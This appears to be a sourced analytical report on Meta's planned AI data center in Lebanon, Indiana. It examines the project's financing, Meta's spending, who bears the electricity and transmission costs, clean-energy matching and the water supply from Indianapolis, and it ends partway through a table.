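Besides Hyperion, Meta is greatly expanding its data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, with the city's support, according to KSL's *Meta announces data center expansion, new community investments in Eagle Mountain*.

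Meta has not announced an expansion in Lebanon. Its buildings there will cover only about 6 percent of the land, about the same share as at the enlarged Hyperion, counting that site's extra 1,400 acres. Open space is therefore normal for Meta and is weak evidence that it plans to add buildings in Lebanon.

Meta could also expand without adding buildings. If it packed equipment as densely as it plans to at Hyperion, Lebanon's 4 million square feet could use about 2 GW. Meta would need a much larger electricity supply, so a request for more power would be an early sign of expansion.

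### Who owns Hyperion

Meta owns 20 percent of Hyperion through a joint venture it formed in October 2025 with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own the other 80 percent. Meta and the funds each pay their share of the $27 billion development cost.

Meta contributed land and the construction it had already done. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a one-time payment of about $3 billion. The funds raised part of their share by selling bonds. Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus once it is finished.

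The first leases last only four years, with options to extend, which would normally worry lenders because a data center this large has few other possible tenants. Meta therefore guaranteed part of the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and certain conditions are met, it must pay the venture an amount that depends on what the campus is then worth, up to a cap. The guarantee made "all the difference" in getting lenders to compete for the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

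The arrangement lets Meta build the campus without putting the full $27 billion of debt on its balance sheet. Investors wanted extra compensation for the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the bonds paid 6.58 percent, close to the return on much riskier "junk" bonds, despite an A+ credit rating that reflects Meta's backing.

Consumer and environmental groups worry about what happens if Meta leaves. In January 2026, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked Louisiana's utility regulators to investigate the financing, arguing that it might leave electricity customers with even less protection from the project's costs. The regulators declined in February, according to Lake. Meta's electricity contract in Louisiana lasts 20 years, so ending a lease after four years would not by itself end the company's obligations to the utility.

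No deal of this kind is known for Lebanon. Meta announced Hyperion's financing ten months after it announced the project, and only about ten months have passed since the groundbreaking in Lebanon, so a similar deal could still follow. If it does, the length of Meta's lease will matter to the city because it would show how long the company has committed to stay.

### What Meta is spending, and on what

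Meta now expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The forecast was $115 billion to $135 billion when the company broke ground in Lebanon. The middle of the new range is almost twice the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025.

The $10 billion announced for Lebanon is only about 7 percent of one year of Meta's capital spending. Even $38 billion, spread evenly over ten years, would be less than 3 percent of each year's spending at the current rate.

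Still, the spending has begun to strain Meta's finances. In the third quarter of 2026 its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital projects, was negative $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Operating profit also fell by 37 percent, but it would have risen without a legal settlement over young people's safety. To keep paying for AI, Meta plans to move money out of its virtual reality business and create a new class of stock.

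Meta says gigawatt sites like Lebanon will support both its core business, advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and its AI ambitions. Zuckerberg describes those ambitions as "personal superintelligence for everyone" in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. Neither Meta nor Indiana has said how Lebanon's capacity will be divided between advertising and AI.

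### Whether the demand will last

The best reason to expect Meta to use the campus is that it keeps running short of computing power. In October 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that its needs had grown beyond what it had expected a quarter earlier, and that it would rent capacity from cloud companies as well as build its own. A company this short of capacity can fill a new building quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to build "tens of gigawatts this decade", of which Lebanon would provide one.

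Meta can also cite its revenue growth, which was 26 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as the year before. If demand for its AI models were weaker than expected, it could use some of the capacity for posts and ads. The rest of the industry is also investing heavily. Gerut reports that Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027.

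But spending on that scale is also a reason for doubt, because it shows only that companies expect demand. If they are wrong, they will all have too much capacity at once, and Meta would be more exposed than some of its rivals. Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other businesses, which helps pay for their data centers. Molla pointed out in *Meta breaks ground on massive $10 billion AI data center* that Meta bears those costs largely on its own, and that operating costs will add substantially to the $10 billion over time.

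Better chips add to the uncertainty. If each megawatt provides more than twice as much computing as it did in Jeffersonville, Meta will need fewer megawatts for the same work. So far, Meta's demand for computing has grown faster than its chips have improved. Its need for new buildings will keep growing only if that continues.

Meta's lease terms at Hyperion suggest that it is not certain either. The company said the four-year leases provide "long-term strategic flexibility", and it gave investors a costly guarantee to get them. It would have had little reason to do so if it were sure it would need the campus for decades.

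Demand is likely to be strong enough for Lebanon's first phase, which Meta expects to open in about a year. The later phases are much harder to predict, because some may not open until the mid-2030s. Meta has not publicly committed to building all six, and the state's sales tax exemption requires only $1 billion of investment.

If demand weakens, Meta is therefore more likely to delay or cancel later phases than to leave a finished campus empty. A delay could be temporary. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI now ranks the site as the largest planned AI data center it tracks. But until Meta built a phase in Lebanon, the city would not receive the $1.5 million a year promised for that phase.

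## Who pays for the electricity and the power lines

Meta has promised to pay for the electricity its Lebanon campus uses, and the head of the local cooperative says large users also pay up front for equipment that serves only them. Neither statement clearly covers the high-voltage lines that the campus needs but will share with other customers. Those lines will cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and customers elsewhere in Indiana may pay part of that. Their share depends partly on whether Meta uses as much power as it has asked for.

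### From the power plant to the campus

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) plans and runs the high-voltage grid that carries electricity from power plants in much of the central United States. The Wabash Valley Power Alliance obtains electricity and sells it wholesale to a group of local cooperatives. One of them, Boone Power, also known as Boone REMC, owns the local network and will serve Meta. Its chief executive, Bill Conley (2026), explained in *From the President and CEO*, a July column for members, that the cooperative does not generate electricity and must by law serve everyone in its territory.

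The four main costs of serving a data center are electricity, reserve capacity, the local connection, and regional upgrades. Reserve capacity means having enough power plants ready for the hours of highest demand, even if they rarely run. The local connection is the substations and transformers for a single customer. Regional upgrades are new or stronger lines that carry power for many customers, which utilities may have to build when one large customer arrives.

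| Cost | Who pays in Lebanon, as far as is known |
|---|---|
| Energy | Meta |
| Reserve capacity | Probably Meta, but the terms are not public |
| Local connection | Meta, up front |
| Regional upgrades | All the utilities that use the lines, so Meta pays a share through its electricity bill |

Wabash Valley Power Alliance calls projects on this scale "monster loads" and says that one can double or triple the electricity a cooperative sells, giving LEAP as an example. If Boone Power bought power or built equipment for Meta and Meta then left, the cooperative's other customers, a few tens of thousands of households and businesses, could not easily absorb the cost.

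### What "full costs" means

Meta promised in its announcement to pay "the full costs for energy used by our data centers". Read literally, that covers only the first row of the table. Bisnow described a broader commitment, saying Meta was working with the two cooperatives to pay all costs of providing energy to the project. Those costs could include power plants and lines, but Meta did not list them.

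Conley wrote in his column that large users pay up front for facilities built only for them, such as dedicated transformers and substations. He also said the agreement with Meta includes "significant financial protections and guarantees" that would keep Boone Power's members from paying project-related costs, even if Meta delayed, shrank or abandoned the project.

This is the strongest public evidence that local customers have some protection. Boone Power is a not-for-profit cooperative, so it has no shareholders who would gain by shifting costs onto its members. But Conley did not give the length of the agreement, the size of the guarantees or the minimum amount Meta must pay each year. The agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check how well it would work.

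As Conley described it, the guarantee protects only Boone Power's members, who are a small part of the population that uses the regional grid. His examples all concern a project that falls short of its plans, and he did not explain what would happen if Meta finished the campus, ran it for ten years and then closed it.

Meta has promised at least $120 million for public infrastructure, and that money will also pay for some transmission lines and utility upgrades. Boone County EDC put the cost of the road work at about $45 million. If the $120 million includes the road work, about $75 million is left for everything else, far less than the new power lines will cost.

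Meta agreed to cover $200 million of energy infrastructure for a data center in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, including "network upgrades, utility substations, and transmission lines", according to Levin (2025), in *Meta Advances Efforts to Power AI Data Centers*. That campus will cost a little over $1 billion, about a tenth of Lebanon's announced price. Meta has not announced a similar figure for energy infrastructure in Lebanon.

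### Wabash Valley's two requests

Wabash Valley has asked MISO for two rounds of new lines and equipment for LEAP, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *LEAP District electricity demand doubles, documents show*. Wabash Valley expected the first round, for 600 MW, to cost $222 million and to be in service by the end of 2026.

The second request raised LEAP's total demand to 1,200 MW because, in Wabash Valley's words, "additional load has committed" to the district. An IEDC spokeswoman said Eli Lilly and Meta needed the extra power to build out their projects and that no other companies had joined. The plan includes more than 30 miles of new line and a substation, with connections to existing lines in nearby Whitestown. Wabash Valley gave a completion date of June 2029 but no cost estimate.

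The first request most likely dates from 2024 and the second from 2025. Wabash Valley filed the second after Meta's tentative deal with Lebanon in November 2024, and argued that approval in 2026 would be too late.

Meta hopes to open its first phase by late 2027 or early 2028, well before the June 2029 date, but that phase can probably run on the first 600 MW. If the phases are equal in size, the first would need about 170 MW. If it still includes four of the ten data center buildings, as in the 2024 plan, it would need about 400 MW. Either amount would leave some power for Lilly, although Lilly's needs are not public.

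The full campus could not run on 600 MW, however, which is further evidence that Peterson's dates apply only to the first phase. That phase also depends on Wabash Valley finishing its earlier work roughly on time. In July 2026, Conley wrote that Wabash Valley was still building its Central Indiana Grid Expansion, a set of high-voltage lines that will serve LEAP and the surrounding region, but he gave no completion date.

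The requests also suggest that Meta's gigawatt covers the whole campus, not just the computers. If the campus needs 1 GW in total, 1,200 MW would leave 200 MW for Lilly. If the computers alone need 1 GW, the whole campus would need 1.2 to 1.5 GW, leaving nothing for Lilly. The comparison with Jeffersonville's buildings, however, slightly favored the larger campus. Wabash Valley also filed its second request before Meta announced the gigawatt, so the plan may have grown since then. If it did, Wabash Valley would need to ask MISO for more.

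### How MISO reviews a request

MISO normally approves new lines in an annual plan, but a utility that cannot wait can ask for an expedited review, as Wabash Valley did. MISO's *Expedited Project Review Results and Recommendations* (2025) describes the process. MISO adds the new customer and the proposed equipment to computer models of the grid. It then simulates the failure of one piece of equipment, and of a second soon after, to see whether other lines would overload or voltages would drop too far. If the new customer causes such a problem, the utility must add more upgrades to fix it.

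The extra upgrades can be minor or nearly as expensive as the original project. In Pontoon Beach, Illinois, the utility Ameren proposed a $102.2 million substation for a new customer using 1,000 MW, and MISO's review added only a $2 million line upgrade. Another Ameren project in Illinois, for a customer using 90 MW, initially cost $24.1 million, and the review led to two more projects costing $20 million. In Missouri, a $98.8 million project for another 1,000 MW customer needed no extra upgrades.

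Wabash Valley's first request was expensive by comparison, at $222 million for 600 MW. LEAP was mostly farmland, so it may have needed more new power lines than a site next to a strong part of the grid. The costs also vary with the equipment each customer builds for itself.

Expedited reviews have become a major way to get new power lines approved. In one annual round, MISO's board approved $12.3 billion of projects, including 49 expedited ones worth $5 billion, according to E&E News' *Central US grid operator approves $12B transmission build-out*. The process may change again soon, because MISO (2026) said in a May 2026 answer to a complaint before federal regulators that it was preparing further filings to help connect new customers and power plants.

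### Who pays for the shared lines

In 2026, Indiana's utility regulators asked the state's electricity suppliers how they divide the cost of connecting large new customers. Duke Energy, which owns much of the high-voltage grid in central and southern Indiana, answered in its *IURC Request to Indiana Electric Utilities regarding Advanced Transmission Technologies* that the grid's owner pays for the upgrades and typically recovers the money from its customers through rates. Duke knew of no MISO mechanism for charging anyone else, including in an expedited review.

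Duke was describing its own system. Wabash Valley Power Alliance answered the same questions in *IURC Request to Indiana Electric Utilities regarding Advanced Transmission Technologies*, but wrote only that MISO and PJM, a neighboring grid operator, handle the matter through their own processes.

In another answer, about new grid technologies, Wabash Valley warned that larger utilities might oppose expensive ones because their own customers would pay more of the cost than Wabash Valley's members would. The answer was not about LEAP, but it shows that customers of other utilities can pay for part of Wabash Valley's spending.

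This is possible because the companies share a grid. Wabash Valley, Duke and the Indiana Municipal Power Agency (IMPA), which supplies city-owned utilities, jointly own a transmission system that reaches about two-thirds of the state, according to IMPA's *Transmission*. In 2026, Duke and IMPA sought state approval for an asset transfer to maintain the joint ownership, according to a July order by the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026).

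Conley compared the new lines to a toll road. They become part of the regional grid, and every utility that uses them pays a fee, which offsets the cost of building them. The comparison is fair, but it also means Meta is only one of the users paying for the lines.

This can help or hurt other customers, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the utilities in an area spend $600 million a year on their shared grid and divide the cost according to peak demand, which totals 6,000 MW. Each utility then pays $100,000 a year per megawatt. Now a data center asks for 1,000 MW, and the new lines add $90 million a year.

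If the data center uses the full 1,000 MW, the utilities divide $690 million by 7,000 MW. The charge falls to about $98,600 per megawatt, so everyone else pays slightly less than before. If it uses only 300 MW, the lines still cost $690 million, but the utilities divide that by 6,300 MW. The charge then rises to about $109,500 per megawatt, nearly 10 percent more than before.

Whether supporters or critics are right about shared lines therefore depends on how much of the campus Meta builds. A minimum payment from Meta would reduce the risk to other customers only if it covered those lines.

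In early 2026, Duke and Wabash Valley began basing their transmission rates on expected costs instead of past ones, according to MISO's *Transmission Rate Information*. This lets the utilities collect money for new lines sooner, so other customers could begin paying before the campus uses enough electricity to contribute much.

MISO charges customers throughout its region the same rate to pay for some lines, which it calls "multi-value projects". These must cost at least $20 million, run at more than 100 kilovolts and meet other criteria, according to a 2020 MISO presentation. Duke's answer indicates that lines for a new customer do not normally qualify, so their cost is shared over a smaller area.

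### The $900 million figure

CAC's Inskeep has estimated the cost of the grid upgrades at $900 million or more. That figure cannot be checked against the two known requests for LEAP, because Wabash Valley had not estimated the second request's cost when it filed. The first accounts for $222 million, so the second and any related work would have to cost at least $678 million to reach $900 million in total.

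A substation project in Indiana that MISO reviewed around the start of 2026 might explain the gap. It led to five related reliability projects costing several hundred million dollars, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Fields 50 Expedited Tx Project Requests, Recommends Several* (2026). Utilities and others in the review questioned who should pay for them. Wabash Valley's second request included a substation in Indiana, and the timing is possible because MISO put some requests from late 2025 into its 2026 plan. But other large customers are also connecting to Indiana's grid, and nobody has confirmed that the substation is for LEAP.

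CAC also says Wabash Valley plans to increase its spending on local transmission projects by 1,300 percent and links the increase to connecting Meta, according to Construction Owners' *Meta Breaks Ground on $10B Indiana Data Center* (2026). That would be fourteen times the earlier amount. The percentage can be misleading, because a supplier that had built few lines would show a huge increase after starting one big project. The claim is consistent with a major expansion for LEAP, but it does not establish the $900 million figure.

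Inskeep's figure, if correct, is the cost of building the upgrades, and other customers will bear only part of it. Utilities recover such costs over decades, and Meta will pay a share through its electricity bills. LEAP's other users and the region's growing towns will also use some of the new capacity. Calculating the burden on everyone else would require knowing which upgrades Meta pays for directly, how much power the campus uses and how the utilities divide the remaining cost.

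### Whether the clean energy will match the campus

Meta has promised to match the campus's electricity use with clean energy, but the totals only have to balance over a whole year. A solar farm's output at noon in June can therefore offset electricity the campus uses on a January night, when other power plants, including some that burn coal or gas, will supply the campus.

Peterson promised that the clean energy would be new supply from solar and wind projects in the region, Kelly reported. So far Meta has supported four new projects in Indiana totaling 409 MW, according to Bisnow. Neither report named the four projects or gave the split between solar and wind.

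Solar and wind farms produce much less over a year than they would at full capacity, because the sun and wind are not constant. If the four projects averaged 25 percent of their capacity, they would generate about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year. A campus with 1 GW of total power would use about 5.3 to 7 terawatt-hours, so the projects would match only about 13 to 17 percent of its use. Even if they averaged 35 percent, which is more typical of a good wind farm, they would match less than a quarter.

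Meta is not breaking its promise to match its electricity use with clean energy, because the campus is not open yet. A first phase with a sixth of the campus's capacity would use about 0.9 to 1.2 terawatt-hours a year, close to what the four projects Meta has announced could supply. A four-building phase would use more than twice as much as the first phase. Matching the full campus would take roughly 2,400 to 3,200 MW of solar and wind running at an average of 25 percent of capacity, or six to eight times as much as Meta has announced.

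Conley described the deal between Meta and the cooperatives differently, calling it a "bring your own energy" type of agreement. He wrote that Meta was investing in "a carbon-free generation source" to meet the campus's expected demand, but did not name the source. "Carbon-free" usually includes nuclear power, and a nuclear plant running 90 percent of the time would need only about 670 to 890 MW of capacity to match the whole campus's electricity use. Conley might also have meant the solar and wind projects.

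Solar farms do little to meet demand on winter evenings, so Wabash Valley would still need reserve capacity from other plants to supply the campus then. A nuclear plant would cover much more of that need. Conley wrote that Wabash Valley protects existing customers by pairing large new ones with additional power resources, but he did not explain how this would work hour by hour.

### The dispute over Hyperion's gas plants

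Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how much can depend on the terms of a power contract. The utility Entergy Louisiana is building gas plants for Meta there, and far more of that deal is public than of the Indiana one because state regulators have to approve the plants. But AP's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions* reports that regulators who read the original contract could not reveal its details.

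Louisiana's regulators voted 4–1 in August 2025 to approve the first three plants, which total about 2.3 GW and cost $3.2 billion. Under the terms described in S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025), Meta's subsidiary will buy power for 15 years and must pay minimum bills that cover all the costs of the three plants during that time. Meta itself provides a guarantee. If the subsidiary ends the agreement early, it must pay a fee that does not cover the full cost of the project. Entergy and the regulators' staff had asked Meta for more but did not get it.

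AP reported that Meta agreed to fund about half the cost of building the plants. This can be consistent with the promise to cover all of it, because gas plants often operate for 30 years or more. If the construction cost is spread over that time, Meta could pay every yearly installment for 15 years and still leave about half of it unpaid.

Entergy's Larry Hand told regulators that the deal would raise or lower a typical customer's monthly bill by about a dollar. But a group of some of the state's largest industrial companies, including Dow and ExxonMobil, warned that existing customers might subsidize the project. These companies do not oppose heavy industry or gas plants, so their objection is harder to dismiss as hostility to data centers.

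In Louisiana, other customers will pay $470 million of the cost of grid work for Meta's data center, including a 60-mile line, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Entergy infrastructure for Meta facility to cost $3 billion*. Meta will pay for a new substation and two 30-mile lines connecting the campus to the grid, and will build six more substations itself, BIZ Magazine reported. Meta is paying for the equipment closest to its campus while customers share the cost of lines farther away, a distinction similar to the one Conley made in Indiana.

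In March 2026, Meta and Entergy agreed on the other seven gas plants, as Blum (2026) reported in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*. Peterson said Meta had worked with Entergy so that the utility's other customers "aren't paying our costs". She also said the plan followed the principles of the White House's ratepayer protection plans, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, expects the deal to save customers more than $2 billion.

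Paul Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputed this in *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (2026). His organization is opposing Entergy's plan before the regulators. He pointed out that the proposed contract lasts 20 years, while Entergy would take 32 years to pay off three of the seven plants. Entergy estimated that about a quarter of the cost of the new plants and batteries would remain unpaid when the contract ended, which Arbaje put at roughly $3.4 billion.

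Other customers could face a larger bill if Meta left sooner. Entergy could ask to keep the plants and charge its other customers for whatever Meta had not paid. According to Arbaje, Entergy would have a reason to do this, because it earns about 9.7 percent profit on its investment in the plants. Meta's minimum payments also leave out the costs of fuel and some maintenance, which Entergy spreads among all its customers. If Meta used less electricity than expected, it would pay less of those costs, even though some of them are fixed.

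Entergy's own figures leave little room for error. It expects $30.4 billion in revenue and $28.5 billion in costs over 20 years, for a benefit of about $1.9 billion. If Meta leaves after 20 years, the benefit falls to $991 million, and a 3.5 percent increase in costs would eliminate it. The estimated capital cost of the first Hyperion project has already risen by about 12 percent. The billions of dollars in losses that Arbaje warns about would occur only if things went wrong, but a cost increase big enough to erase the benefit would not be unusual.

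Meta also resisted a subpoena that required it to support its claims about jobs, investment and electricity demand. In August 2026, a judge refused to cancel the subpoena, and Meta asked the full commission to review the decision. Until then, Entergy had relied on Meta's own demand figure and had not tested lower ones.

| Contract term | Hyperion's first three plants | Hyperion's seven proposed plants | Lebanon |
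|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 years | 20 years | Not public |
| Minimum payments | Cover the plants' costs during the contract | Cover construction and fixed costs, but not fuel | Not public |
| If Meta leaves early | A fee that does not cover the full cost | Other customers may have to pay what remains | Guarantees if Meta delays, shrinks or cancels the project; amounts not public |

Lebanon's risks are probably smaller in one respect, because neither Meta nor the cooperatives have announced gas plants for the campus. If Meta pays solar and wind developers directly and later leaves, Boone Power's members will not owe money on those projects. But members could still have to pay if Wabash Valley builds or contracts for other plants to keep the campus running at night and the guarantees Conley described prove too small.

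### Indiana's rules for large users

Indiana has tried to limit how much of these costs utilities can pass on to other customers. State lawmakers and the governor's administration promised that data centers would bear 80 percent of certain costs, according to *CAC Urges Rejection of I&M's More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan* (2025), by Citizens Action Coalition (CAC). The utility Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) wants to build and buy power plants for Amazon and Google data centers. CAC estimated the plan would cost more than $7 billion and argued in testimony to state regulators that it did not follow the 80 percent rule.

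Even with full compliance, other customers could still be responsible for up to $1.4 billion if the rule covered all of a $7 billion plan. A percentage alone may therefore not reassure customers when the projects are this large. The $7 billion total is an estimate by CAC, which was arguing against the plan.

Conley said the agreement with Meta prevents any project costs from falling on Boone Power's members. If he is right, the agreement protects them better than the 80 percent rule would. He did not cite that rule as a protection for them, and I&M does not serve Lebanon. Duke's customers share the regional grid but are not members of the cooperative, so his assurance does not cover them.

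## How much water the campus will use

Meta's deal with Lebanon provides up to 500,000 gallons of water a day for the first phase, and the company has asked for 3 million a day for the full campus. Actual use will probably be much lower, because Meta says its cooling system will need no water for most of the year. At Meta's usual efficiency, the finished campus would use roughly 190 million to 370 million gallons a year, compared with about 1.1 billion if it used the full 3 million every day. Lebanon does not have enough water of its own for LEAP, so it is buying more from Indianapolis.

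### Why LEAP lacked water

Lebanon sits between two watersheds, so water drains away from the city, and it has no major aquifer nearby. The city's leaders had been looking for more water since at least 2006, according to the Daily Journal's *Citizens Energy, Lebanon to tap drinking water fund*.

LEAP made this old problem urgent. Eli Lilly reserved 800,000 gallons of water a day, and by spring 2024 the city of about 17,000 people had promised all it could supply. Lebanon then halted new housing and other development, and no more companies could join LEAP until the city found another source.

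### The Wabash pipeline

The IEDC wanted to pipe up to 100 million gallons of water a day to LEAP from aquifers beside the Wabash River, 35 miles away near Lafayette in Tippecanoe County. That is more than 30 times what Meta later requested. The IEDC hoped to attract a water-intensive chip factory, and other parts of central Indiana might have used some of the water too, according to State Affairs' *Your questions answered*. *Water Theft in the Heartland*, an article by the advocacy group CASSE, put the pipeline's cost at $2 billion.

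The Indiana Economic Development Corp. reported that two proposed wells could sustainably produce more than 30 million gallons a day with little effect on homeowners' wells, because large wells beside the Wabash draw much of their water from the river. The consultants Haley & Aldrich (2024) reviewed the work for a Lafayette-area committee and found the aquifer analysis sound, but they calculated that pumping 30 million gallons a day would reduce the river's flow in very dry periods by about 7 to 12 percent. If the reduction grew in proportion, pumping 100 million gallons a day would reduce the flow by 23 to 40 percent.

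Residents also worried about their wells. Several reported sulfurous water and gravel after four days of test pumping, according to Citizens Action Coalition's *LEAP Project threatens Hoosier water and wallets*. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that the tests were responsible. The water would not have returned to the Lafayette area. The plan was to treat it after use and release it into Eagle Creek or a tributary of the White River, The Paper (2023) reported.

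In November 2023, Tippecanoe County's commissioners voted unanimously to ban large water withdrawals and transfers for nine months (Inside INdiana Business, *In defiance of IEDC, Tippecanoe County passes ban on large water withdrawals*). They later extended the ban (Indianapolis Business Journal, *Tippecanoe County extends pipeline moratorium as IEDC eyes other options*).

A study ordered by Governor Holcomb found that water withdrawals in north-central Indiana had fallen over two decades, according to Indiana Public Media's *North-central water withdrawals in decline, Indiana Finance Authority reports* (2024). The decline weakens any claim that demand there was already growing out of control, but it does not show how much water the region could safely export.

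The state paused the pipeline but may return to it. Mayor Gentry said Lebanon might still need another water source someday, possibly the Wabash, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Potential water project poised to deliver 25M gallons a day*.

### Water from Indianapolis

Lebanon's new supplier is Citizens Energy Group, the public utility that serves Indianapolis (unrelated to Citizens Action Coalition). Citizens had earlier backed out of a smaller plan to supply LEAP with 10 million gallons a day (InkFreeNews, *Citizens Energy Backs Out Of Massive LEAP District Pipeline*). In 2024 it agreed to provide up to 25 million gallons a day. Lebanon Utilities will buy the water wholesale and sell it to customers in the city and LEAP.

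A state review, the Indiana Finance Authority's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), compared this plan with the alternatives:

| Source | Likely supply, gallons a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, Indianapolis | Up to 25 million | In stages, 2027 to 2031 |
| More wells in Lebanon | 1–2 million | No estimate |
| Wells in Clinton County | 3–5 million | 4–8 years |
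| Wells by the Wabash, Tippecanoe County | More than 30 million, according to the IEDC | 5–10 years |
| A reservoir on Sugar Creek | No estimate | 20–25 years |

Wells in Clinton County could have supplied Meta's full request, although perhaps not in time. Lebanon needs the much larger Indianapolis project because it also wants to serve Lilly, future LEAP tenants and its own growth. In 2024, planners expected the project's 25 million gallons a day to meet LEAP's needs for 15 to 20 years, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Proposed Citizens LEAP pipeline approved for $325M in state loans*.

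Deliveries should start on January 1, 2027, at up to 2 million gallons a day, according to Lebanon Utilities' *Wholesale Water Frequently Asked Questions*. The limit should rise to 10 million gallons a day on January 1, 2028, and 25 million on January 1, 2031. Citizens has to lay 52 miles of water mains and expand two treatment plants. It began work on one plant in January 2026 and on the first of the listed mains in May.

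Landowners and neighbors have resisted parts of the route. More than 30 owners who tried to keep Citizens off their land have reached agreements with it, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Citizens Energy reaches agreements on multiple eminent domain cases for LEAP-related project*. In Hendricks County, residents are fighting a $48 million pumping station and two large tanks. Citizens had already tried a site in Whitestown, where neighbors also objected. McCoy (2026) wrote in *Fight over water for LEAP spreads to Hendricks County* that members of Hendricks County's plan commission criticized the project in August but seemed unsure whether they could block it.

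A short delay in building the new mains might not affect Meta's first phase. The state's July 2026 review found that Lebanon had a strong water supply for existing users and projects to which it had already allocated water. Meta's later phases depend more on the new mains.

### Objections in Indianapolis

Twenty-one of the 24 members of the Indianapolis city-county council signed a letter about the project's environmental risks and lack of transparency, according to ENR's *Indiana Advances $560M Water Supply Plan for Mega Projects Despite Objections*. Much of the concern is about Eagle Creek Reservoir, which lies in a popular park.

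Citizens Energy Group answered in its *Citizens-Lebanon Water Supply Program* (2026) that it would take only 1 million to 3 million gallons a day more from Eagle Creek than the roughly 10 million it takes now, for a total of about 14 percent of the water flowing through. The rest of Lebanon's supply would come from other parts of the utility's system, which draws mainly on rivers and reservoirs. Citizens also pointed out that during an extreme drought in 2025 it kept up the levels of Eagle Creek and two other reservoirs by drawing on a fourth, a former quarry. This is good evidence that the system can cope with drought, but the system was not yet supplying Lebanon then.

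Lebanon has not decided where to release the wastewater, and state environmental regulators will have to approve the location. The city now releases treated wastewater into Prairie Creek, which is outside the watershed that supplies Citizens. If that continues, Indianapolis will lose even the water that Meta and other users return to the sewer. Sending the treated wastewater back to Eagle Creek would solve that problem, but people who use the park worry about pollution and algae.

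### Who pays, and what Meta's $120 million covers

Citizens now estimates that its project will cost just over $560 million, up from about $450 million in 2024. Lebanon is also borrowing for its own connections, including $71.7 million for nearly ten miles of pipe, two tanks and a pumping station. Both utilities are using low-interest loans from the state's revolving fund.

Citizens says its other customers will pay nothing and that LEAP's tenants will eventually cover the cost. Gentry made a similar promise to people in Lebanon. He described two utility districts, one for the existing city and one for LEAP, with LEAP paying for the project.

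These promises protect households but leave some risk with the state. The IEDC has set aside $50 million of state money for loan payments in the first five years, before the system is fully running. The loans to Citizens are "non-recourse", so Citizens does not have to repay them itself if LEAP brings in too little money. The loss could then fall on the state fund, whose limits Inskeep had already criticized. The fund had recently been lending about $500 million a year across Indiana, and this project could borrow more than that, although over several years.

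Lebanon's customers may not be completely protected either. According to the state's review, the utility may need to consider adjusting monthly rates to repay the $71.7 million loan. The review does not specify whether any increase would apply only to LEAP.

Meta's contribution is part of its promise to spend more than $120 million on public infrastructure. Gerber reported that this includes over $75 million for water and wastewater and about $45 million for roads. Together these total about $120 million, which leaves little for the transmission lines and utility upgrades that Meta also mentioned.

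The $75 million is roughly in line with Meta's share of the new supply. Meta has asked for 3 million gallons a day, which is 12 percent of the 25 million that Citizens will provide, and 12 percent of $560 million is about $67 million. However, Meta has not published a list of the projects it will fund, and some of the money is for wastewater. Boone County EDC describes the $75 million as part of Meta paying the full cost of its own service, so at least some of it is a payment for service rather than a donation.

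### How the cooling works

In its announcement, Meta described a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water. It did not publish the design, but systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. Pumps send cool liquid through pipes to metal plates mounted on the chips.
2. The liquid absorbs the chips' heat and flows away warm.
3. It passes through a heat exchanger, where the heat moves through metal walls into outside air or into a second loop of water. The liquids do not mix.
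4. Fans blow the heat outdoors, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips.

The loop reuses its liquid, but the heat still has to leave the building. In cool weather, fans alone can remove it. When the outside air is too warm for that, operators can either run refrigeration equipment, which uses more electricity, or evaporate water to cool the air. The evaporated water has to be replaced.

Meta's usual design sends liquid to the chips at 30°C (86°F), according to the trade publication PPC Land. Indiana's air is cooler than that for most of the year, so it can cool the liquid without evaporating water. This would explain how Meta can use no cooling water most of the time and still need a large allotment for the hottest days. Sinks and toilets will also use some water all year.

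Meta's water request is consistent with a cooling system that uses evaporation as a backup. A campus running at a full gigawatt would produce about 24 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours, so cooling the whole campus that way would take more than 9 million gallons a day, three times what Meta requested.

### From the allotment to a yearly total

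The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Meta's planned $800M investment in Lebanon could lead to $4.8B* reported an allotment of 500,000 gallons of water a day for the first phase, with additional allotments for later phases. WISH-TV reported that Meta had requested a total of 3 million gallons a day, phased in from 2027 to 2031, and up to 1.5 million gallons a day of wastewater service. Lebanon has not published the later allotments, though six phases at 500,000 gallons each would total 3 million. Meta made the request in 2024, before it announced the campus's 1-gigawatt capacity or closed-loop cooling.

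Meta's water allotment is a limit that has to cover the busiest day. If Meta uses no water for more than half the year, it can use at most about half the yearly ceiling. Its usual efficiency suggests it would use even less. PPC Land reports that Meta's data centers use 0.20 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, compared with an industry average of 1.80. Once the Lebanon campus is complete, its computers would use about 3.5 to 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, depending on how busy they are and what the 1-gigawatt figure includes.

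| Gallons a year | First phase | Six equal phases |
|---|---|---|
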